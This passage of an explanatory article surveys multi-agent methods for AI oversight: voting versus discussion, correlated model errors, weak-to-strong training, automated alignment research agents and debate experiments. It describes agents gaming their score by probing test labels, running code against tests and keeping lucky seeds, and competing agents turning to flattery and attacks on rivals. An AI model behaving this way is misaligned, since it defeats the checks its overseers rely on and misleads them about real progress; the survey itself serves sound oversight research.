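| Every agent reads some of the others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting did better even though it used far less computing power. It needed five answers per question. A discussion among all the agents needs 15 answers for two rounds and 30 for five, and the agents also have to read each other's work.

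The averages somewhat exaggerate how badly discussion did. In arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of full discussion. Without that benchmark, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with discussion, while Llama still scores about two and a half points higher with voting. Du and colleagues had found discussion far better than voting in arithmetic. The two studies used different models and different numbers of voters, but it is unclear why their results differ so sharply. It is safer to conclude that discussion adds little to a vote on these tasks than that it does harm.

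A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a similar result. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 75.7% for one copy to 94.0% with the best form of discussion and 94.3% with a vote.

### Why talking may not help on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. In each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent it sees give that answer.

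Suppose an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.7. It reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average, 3.5 of them are right and 1.5 are wrong. The expected weights become 10.5 and 4.5, and 10.5 / 15 is still 0.7. In general,

E[p_{i,t} | α_{t−1}] = p_{i,t−1},

where p_{i,t} is agent i's belief in the correct answer after round t, and α_{t−1} stands for all the weights before that round. This holds as long as the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief in the correct answer as it does. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since it goes up and down but has no tendency to do either. One discussion may lead the agents to the truth and another may lead them away from it, and on average the two cancel out.

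The proof assumes that agents only count answers. Discussion would improve an agent that recognises good arguments and worsen one that falls for bad ones, but the proof can't show which happens in practice because its model leaves arguments out. Choi and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, and in them the agents' average individual accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round. Discussion probably also makes the answers more alike. That would leave fewer independent opinions to pool, which would explain why a vote held after discussion can do worse than one held before.

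In the theory, discussion can help if right answers are more likely to survive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's accuracy in formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires an answer key, so it can't work on open questions. A practical substitute is to let agents keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority. That raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from a simple vote.

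Other comparisons are also unfavourable to discussion. An evaluation of five discussion methods, on nine benchmarks with four base models, found that they did not reliably beat a single model that reasons step by step or chooses the most common of several answers it generates, even when discussion used more computing power. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that models often switch from correct to incorrect answers after reading other models' reasoning, and that accuracy can fall even when strong models outnumber weak ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that ordinary discussion lacks varied initial viewpoints and a reliable way for agents to communicate how confident they are.

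### Whether different models make different mistakes

One way to get more variety is to use different models. This significantly improved discussion in the evaluation of five methods, and the small trial with ChatGPT and Bard also suggests that it helps. Giving copies of one model different roles is a weaker substitute. When Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to act as, for instance, a doctor or a mathematician, the best discussion scored higher than a vote in medicine (84.2% to 82.4%) but lower in school maths (89.0% to 93.7%).

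Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared companies and designs, so a panel may lose some of the variety it needs as its members improve.

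Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of similar size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

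This is 0.33 for three independent forecasters and about 0.85 for three with a correlation of 0.77, so the correlated panel is equivalent to roughly 1.2 independent forecasters.

A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote missed some of these because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

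### Telling the agents that only one can win

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* analyses the incentives in discussions where agents seek consensus and in those where they hold opposing positions. It concludes that both suffer from what it calls "debate hacking", so competition may not be a remedy for agents that agree too readily.

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of competition by telling each agent that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would receive nothing and lose its place on the platform. The instructions still put completing the task first. One group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and a larger one had ten models.

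The groups answered difficult search questions, wrote research proposals and composed persuasive essays. Ma and colleagues measured the results in four ways:

- Accuracy: the share of responses that contained the correct answer, for the search questions.
- Factuality: for the open-ended tasks, a model split each answer into claims, checked them against Google results and gave each claim 0, 0.5 or 1.
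- Topic shift: how often the agents' answers moved away from the assigned topic over the rounds, according to a statistical measure of similarity.
- Over-competition: a model scored each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated self-praise and personal attacks.

Some trials included a "fair judge", a separate agent that scored every proposal for qualities such as correctness and clarity and sent its advice to the whole group. The four-agent group had the following results.

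| Task and measure | Ordinary discussion | One winner | One winner, with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

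The competitive instructions most often produced self-praise, then inflammatory language and attacks on other agents. The effect was much larger in the open-ended tasks, where no correct answer limits what an agent can claim. Topic shift rose from 14.7% to 80.7% in the essays, but fell from 25.4% to 17.5% in the research proposals.

The fair judge reduced over-competition and recovered part of the lost factuality, but it also halved accuracy on the search questions. With ten agents, the drop was even larger, from 0.23 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge's advice made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search needs. A supervisor who looked only at the agents' tone would have wrongly concluded that the judge helped on the search task.

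Ma and colleagues also tried a judge that favoured certain agents whatever they wrote. This bias mainly increased flattery. When the agents judged each other instead, over-competition fell, but in later rounds they increasingly criticised opponents to avoid losing their place.

The agents in this experiment had no opposing answers to defend, so it doesn't test debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. The stakes also existed only in the agents' instructions, so the models may partly have been acting out a dramatic scenario. The experiment still illustrates a risk relevant to debate, since a zero-sum reward encourages self-praise if it impresses the judge.

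### Giving agents different information

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, takes a different approach, modelled on auditing and peer review. His system writes documents from a set of source texts, and three of its agents do the main work:

| Agent | Sees the sources | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Yes | Writes and revises the draft |
| Corroborator | Yes | Compares the draft's claims with the sources |
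| Critic | No | Scores the draft's clarity, coherence and completeness from 0 to 100 |

The Corroborator first checks each draft for unsupported claims and returns it to the Composer if it finds any. Otherwise the Critic scores the draft, and the cycle repeats until the score reaches 85. The Critic can't consult source documents, regardless of its instructions, because the software gives it no function for opening them. This restriction exists because a reviewer who knows the evidence may overlook gaps in a draft's argument, whereas the Critic has only what a reader would have.

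Waites reports that the system completed 69% of 474 tasks. The Corroborator found at least one unsupported claim in 52% of the 733 documents it examined. Among 98 tasks with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts.

In one of these tasks, a user asked for a summary of a literature review, but the source was only a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Composer first invented themes, then pointed out the mismatch without offering anything usable, and the Corroborator rejected both attempts. The third attempt, a plain bibliography, passed the factual check but scored 28 with the Critic. In its fourth attempt, the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and proposed four alternatives, which scored 85. It had not been instructed to refuse, but the two checks together had ruled out both invention and a useless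 answer.

The example shows how divided roles can work, but Waites's figures can't show that the division caused the improvement. He didn't compare the system with a single agent or with a version whose Critic could read the sources. Scores rose partly because of the system's design, since drafts were revised until the Critic approved them. Waites also treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of careful checking, but deciding by coin toss would produce a similar split. Only a comparison with human fact-checkers could show how many verdicts were right.

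A further complication is that a user supervised the work throughout. The system also wrote the paper about itself, with access to theories of institutional design that may have influenced the refusal, although Waites mentions an earlier case without such access. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models. Separating their information prevents an agent from relying on evidence it should judge without, but it doesn't remove a misconception they all share.

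### Agreement as evidence of alignment

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and all three give the same answer. If their errors are independent, that answer is right with a probability of

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%.

If they always err together, the probability is still 70%. The supervisor sees the same unanimous answer in both cases. To tell them apart, she needs questions that resemble the ones she cares about but have known answers, and she has few or none for work beyond human judgement.

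Using another model to check the answer has the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues let models grade other models, with the grader's own answers as the answer key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. This is also a concern for juries of AI judges.

Alignment adds a further difficulty because the models have to agree on what people want as well as on facts. Models that learned from the same flawed ratings may all favour confident prose, and discussion gives them no new information about their users. In Choi and colleagues' benchmark of people's preferences between two chatbot answers, Qwen matched the human choice 47.7% of the time alone, 48.7% with a vote and at most 50.7% after discussion, all close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

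Du and colleagues suggested that developers could train the original model on the answers its copies agree on. This would save much human labelling, but it would also teach the model any mistake its copies share, and the copies would then agree on that mistake more often.

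## Teams of models that work on training a stronger one

Developers can train a model on labels from separate models instead of on answers from its own copies. But if the model in training is more capable than any other, the labels will come from weaker models and some will be wrong.

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher). The teacher stands in for human supervisors, and the student for an AI system more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setting in 2023. A typical experiment has four steps:

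1. Researchers train the teacher on questions with correct answers.
2. The teacher labels a second set of questions and gets some of them wrong.
3. The student trains on the teacher's labels without seeing the correct ones.
4. Researchers test the student on new questions and report PGR, for which the ceiling is a student trained on correct labels.

The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) mentions one hypothesis for why this happens, that a large model already has the relevant knowledge and training only has to bring it out. Suppose the teacher labels photos of dogs and wolves but confuses the two when a photo is blurred. If the student can already tell dogs from wolves, the labels mainly show it which distinction the researchers want. To copy the teacher's mistakes, it would also have to learn when the teacher confuses the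 two.

This works less well as the teacher falls further behind the student. Liu and Alahi varied how long they trained an image-recognition teacher and found that PGR fell steadily as the gap widened. An early remedy added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that this raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gaps on language tasks. The added term does not change the teacher's labels, which other researchers have tried to improve by using several teachers.

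### Specialist teachers

Liu and Alahi's method, co-supervised learning, replaces one generalist teacher with several specialists. Nobody knows the correct labels, so somebody has to decide which specialist to trust on each example. They leave that decision to the student:

1. The student first trains on a generalist teacher's labels.
2. Specialist teachers label every example.
3. For each example, the method picks the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current answer.
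4. It discards the specialist's label if that label is not among the student's top three guesses. A second check compares the main student with a copy trained on that specialist's field.
5. The student trains on the labels that are left, and the process repeats with a larger number of narrower specialists.

In symbols, step 3 chooses

ẑ = arg max_z p(z | x) · p(ŷ | x, z),

where x is the example, ŷ is the student's current answer, p(z | x) is the probability that x belongs to specialist z's field, and p(ŷ | x, z) is the probability that specialist z gives to the student's answer.

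Suppose a photo shows a sparrow, and the student labels it a finch. A specialist in birds rates "finch" as plausible, while a specialist in vehicles doesn't, so the method picks the bird specialist as the teacher. The student's label is wrong, but it is close enough to select a teacher whose own label is "sparrow".

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. The teachers were built on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student on the much stronger DINOv2. Liu and Alahi divided the categories among two, then four, then eight teachers. Each doubling raised the teachers' accuracy by over five points when the right specialist was always chosen. The student's own choices captured about two thirds of that improvement. With eight teachers and filtered labels, the method beat a single teacher by more than 15% in PGR. On a second collection, which mixes photos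 with sketches, paintings and other styles, six teachers brought gains of 14% to 17%.

Specialisation seems to matter more than the number of teachers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled the votes of teachers that didn't specialise in different fields. The teachers were 17 copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained on different random samples of the same science questions. Pooling raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student's accuracy stayed at 68.2%. With seven copies of a larger teacher, label accuracy rose by two points and the largest student's accuracy by less than one. The tasks and models differ from Liu and Alahi's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

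Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition and say it is unclear whether their results carry over to language or to learning human preferences. The filter is also a concern for alignment because it drops labels that the student finds implausible. This helps if the student usually knows better, but if the student had a mistaken idea of what people want, the filter would remove the labels needed to correct the mistake.

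### MACPO: teachers and student learn from each other

Liu and Alahi assume that the teachers don't change, because human experts can hardly be improved further. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its method, multi-agent contrastive preference optimization, the student learns from the teachers, which then learn from the student.

Each training example pairs a good answer with a bad answer to the same question. The good answer comes from another model, because models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to deteriorate. The bad answer comes from the "negative student", a copy of the model being trained. Lyu and colleagues first train negative teachers on known bad answers, then train the negative student on what those teachers write. The idea is that a model benefits most from unlearning the mistakes it would make itself.

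One round goes as follows:

1. Each teacher answers every question.
2. For each question, the method keeps the answer with the lowest perplexity for the student, which is the one whose wording surprises it least.
3. The negative student writes a bad answer to each question.
4. The student trains on these pairs.
5. The updated student answers the same questions, and its answers become the teachers' good examples.
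6. Each teacher's negative copy writes the bad examples for that teacher.
7. Each teacher trains on its own pairs, and the next round begins.

The negative models do not change after they have been set up. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = L_DPO + γ · L_SFT

L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

L_SFT = −Σ_j log π_θ(y_{w,j} | y_{w,<j}, x)

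where

- x is a question, y_w the good answer and y_l the bad one
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen reference model, usually the model before this training
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1
- β sets how strongly changes from the reference model count
- E is the average over all pairs
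- y_{w,j} is the j-th word or word fragment of the good answer, and y_{w,<j} is everything before it
- γ is the weight of the second term, which Lyu and colleagues set to 0.2

The first term, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Suppose training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one. With β = 1, the value of σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the DPO loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.22. This loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls by a larger factor. The second term counteracts this by rewarding the model for making the good answer likely.

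Lyu and colleagues used three teachers with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3) and a student with 70 billion (Llama 2). The questions came from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of conversations with human ratings. HH-RLHF has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model scored the students' answers from 0 to 100. In the table, "self-rewarding" means a student rates its own answers and learns from the better ones.

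| Method | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weak labels | 38.3 | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Weak labels with the confidence term | 37.1 | 59.3 | 50.8 |
| Self-rewarding, best round on average | 51.8 | 57.8 | 60.1 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 63.5 |

People compared 100 pairs of answers from each of the three test sets and preferred MACPO's answers to those of the confidence-term method in 91, 69 and 90 cases. The confidence-term method may have done poorly partly because it was designed for classification, and Lyu and colleagues had to adapt it to written answers.

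With one teacher, the student's performance on all three test sets began to fall after the second round, but with three teachers it kept improving. Results were also worse when the student learned from its own good answers, or when Lyu and colleagues froze the teachers after the initial training.

The last of these findings makes the method harder to apply to superalignment. If the teachers represent people, nobody can update them by gradient descent on the student's answers. If the teachers are already aligned AI models, every round moves them closer to the student they are supposed to correct. Outside judges found that both sides improved in these experiments, but there would be no such judges for a student beyond human judgement. Rising agreement between teachers and student could then also mean that the teachers had adopted the student's flaws.

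The method also needs answers that someone has recognised as bad. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on correct answers, so it lacks the ceiling needed to calculate a PGR.

### Debate as help for the teacher

A stronger model can also help a teacher label more accurately. Sang and colleagues tried this with SciQ, a collection of school science questions, which they turned into statements that a model has to accept or reject. The teacher had 1.8 billion parameters. The student and the helpers each had 7 billion, and the helpers were versions of the same model without the extra training. In one arrangement, two helpers argued for and against each answer for up to three rounds before the teacher labelled it. In another, one helper supplied background knowledge about the question without taking a side.

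| Help for the teacher | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, 1 round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs pooled | 76.8% | 85.1% |

Debate made the labels slightly worse, though less so with more rounds. In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". The teacher rejected this answer when it judged without the debate. In the debate, one helper argued that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms, while the other correctly said that the field studies compounds containing carbon. The teacher then accepted "hydrogen".

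Sang and colleagues suspect that the helpers were poor at following instructions and that the long exchange overwhelmed the small teacher. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with definite answers. This last explanation is less convincing, because the theoretical case for debate is about such questions. Nobody had trained the helpers to debate or the teacher to judge, so the experiment is weak evidence against debate.

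*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) uses debate to help a weak model teach a stronger one. Two copies of the strong model argue for opposing answers over three turns. The weak model then trains on questions with correct labels, with the debate included as context, so it can learn which kinds of argument to trust. Several weak models trained this way pool their judgements, which helps them cope with long arguments, and the strong student trains on the resulting labels. The debate is used only to improve those labels, and the debaters don't learn from winning or losing as they would in reinforcement learning on a debate reward.

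Lang and colleagues report better alignment on OpenAI's weak-to-strong language tasks, and conclude that debate can help a weak model get trustworthy information from an untrustworthy strong one. The training probably explains at least part of the contrast with the 2024 result, but the two studies also differ in their models and their use of pooled judgements. Lang and colleagues' method depends on questions with known answers. For superhuman work, the teacher would have to learn to read debates on questions people can check, then apply that skill to questions people can't.

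### Nine agents in search of a better method

Anthropic used nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, to search for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the experiment, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives the technical details. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and run experiments in its own isolated computing environment. The agents shared findings in a forum and code through common storage, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

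The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. As a baseline, two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage over people. The researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more working hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to suit the test questions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

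Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. With its settings adjusted but its design unchanged, the agents' best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was about double the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at checking code.

Many of the agents' methods relied on what the student had already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly from the student's answers to several wordings of the question. It trained the student on the corrected labels, used the improved student to correct them again, and repeated this once more. Liu and Alahi had similarly alternated between training the student and updating the labels. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, favoured students whose choice stayed the same when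 the two answers were swapped. These methods can draw out what a student has learned, but a student can be consistent and still be wrong about what people want.

#### Whether working as a team helped

The clearest evidence concerns the agents' starting points. In the main run, each agent received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or changing the weight of different training examples. This team scored 0.97. A second team of nine, which received no such suggestions, scored almost three times the human baseline, or somewhat less than 0.69.

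Wen, Qiu and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort the ideas into 11 families and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families would give about 3.2 bits, and nine agents in the same family would give 0. Without assigned starting points, the agents quickly crowded into a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. With them, the variety lasted. This fits the finding that copies of one model also share misconceptions when they discuss a question. But there was only one team in each condition, so chance may account for part of the difference in scores.

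In earlier trial runs, the agents made less progress when they were given more detailed guidance, either a prescribed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The fixed workflow led them to run full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale.

There is less evidence about sharing findings. The trial runs compared three ways for agents to read each other's findings, and copying all findings into every agent's sandbox worked better than giving the agents a search tool. With local copies, the agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for. None of these comparisons included agents that worked alone, so it is unknown how much the collaboration contributed.

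#### Attempts to game the task

The agents repeatedly found ways to raise their score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- For code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models made more mistakes.
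- Some agents tried many random starting values, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next.
- Agents changed their prediction for a single test question, resubmitted, and saw from the score whether the new prediction was correct.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. No agent on the team was assigned to look for cheating, so people had to find it. They could do so because the methods were still understandable and the correct labels existed.

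#### From small models to production

Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its production training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would perform at that scale.

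Wen, Qiu and colleagues blame the larger model's preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and think letting it reason first might work better. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single, objective score, which most alignment problems lack. It hopes that a sufficiently general weak-to-strong method could later train agents to evaluate research that is harder to score. That method would have to work on tasks where nobody can calculate a PGR, but the trial with Sonnet 4 suggests that even a change of model and data can remove the gain.

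## A critic that helps a weaker AI judge

None of Anthropic's nine research agents had the job of finding fault with the others' work, so when the agents cheated, people had to notice. In a debate, at least one agent has that job. Experiments since 2022 have given mixed results on whether this helps a weaker judge. The clearest early gains came when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

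### Stories the judge cannot read

The first tests used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer and to support their arguments with extracts. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, and could search the story. The extracts made them more accurate, but the arguments didn't. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), writers also rebutted each other's arguments, and judges had up to five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

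These judges could partly check the story for themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw none of the story except short quotes that the debaters picked and software certified as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. For comparison, some judges questioned a single consultant, who had to defend either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which AI models did all the arguing.

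| Who argued, who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, AI model (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate made no difference with GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant defending a wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote that evidence.

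In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge with the full story was right 92.5% of the time. With that accuracy as the ceiling and the unaided judge's as the floor, debate has a PGR of about 0.62. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. When Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the models were, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since models will presumably become more persuasive as they become more capable.

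However, a hidden text gives debaters only one kind of advantage over the judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this line of research, describes debaters with an "information advantage or skill advantage." A quote from the story can remove an information advantage at once, but it helps much less when the judge has all the information and can't follow the reasoning.

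### When nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued about questions from nine tasks, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, acted as judges.

On the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate again helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the article. Five other tasks, in subjects such as maths, logic and science, had no hidden information. On these, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were less accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. Debate made no significant difference on the ninth task, which combined text and images.

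Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from, and Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, so the two judges of intermediate strength provide the best evidence on oversight. They gained little or nothing. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training partly explains this, because it prepares models to answer questions directly and rarely to assess a dispute. They also found that one round of argument worked about as well as three.

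### Consultants who have to lie

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. Their consultant, like those in the earlier studies, defended the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with such a consultant will be right 50% of the time, however much the consultant knows.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the AI choose which answer to defend. He argued that this can work even with an untrustworthy model, as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Letting the AI choose changes the comparison a great deal, because a judge who always believes the AI will be right as often as it is. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

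Michael and colleagues made the consultant lie to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which the model learns only to sound right. This is a good way to test whether a judge can resist a deceptive adviser, but a poor guide to how much accuracy a supervisor would gain by replacing an ordinary AI adviser with a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use has the structure of consultancy, since a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But everyday assistants are not instructed to defend an answer picked at random.

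Kenton and colleagues also compared the two methods when the model could choose which answer to defend. On the questions with hidden articles, open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts than debate, but judges were about as easy to convince when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. With an opponent present, judges noticed wrong choices far more often but also rejected more of the right ones. This could be a good trade if the verdicts are used as a training reward, because a judge who merely agrees with the model reinforces its mistakes.

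Another way to strengthen the baseline is to let the judge hear both sides without having them respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy on its harder questions was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants arguing separately for opposite answers, and 65.7% with a debate. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for more than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant.

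### The proposer-critic experiment

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, combined the two harder conditions. The judge saw everything the debaters saw, and no model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. Their version of debate has four steps:

1. The proposer solves a problem.
2. The critic reads the solution, agrees or disagrees with it, and gives reasons.
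3. Both speak for two rounds, without seeing the other's speech from the same round.
4. The judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The critic and the proposer both win when the critic rightly agrees, so the game is not zero-sum. The theorems about the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed therefore don't apply to it. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also tried a shorter version of each method. The judge saw only the solution in the shorter version of consultancy, and the solution and the critic's first statement in the shorter version with a critic.

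The tasks have answers that a computer can check. The code task had 976 programming contest problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic task was ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get exactly the right result.

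In each of five pairings, one model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge.

#### Measuring the judge with macro-F1

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything. On the logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 72 of 119 correctly, so a judge who approved every solution would be right 60.5% of the time without having examined any of them. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each label, the F1 score is

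F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For the label "correct", a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is an incorrect one that it accepts, and a miss is a correct one that it rejects. The label "incorrect" has an F1 score of its own, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The published percentages for Opus 4.6, with Opus 4.5 as judge, correspond to these counts:

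| | Consultancy: accepted | Consultancy: rejected | Debate: accepted | Debate: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 correct solutions | 69 | 3 | 71 | 1 |
| 47 incorrect solutions | 33 | 14 | 22 | 25 |

With consultancy, the F1 score is 138 / (138 + 33 + 3) = 0.79 for "correct" and 28 / (28 + 3 + 33) = 0.44 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.62. With debate, the two scores are 0.86 and 0.68, and macro-F1 is 0.77. A judge that accepted everything would have a macro-F1 of 0.38, because its F1 score for "incorrect" would be 0.

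#### Gains on three pairings

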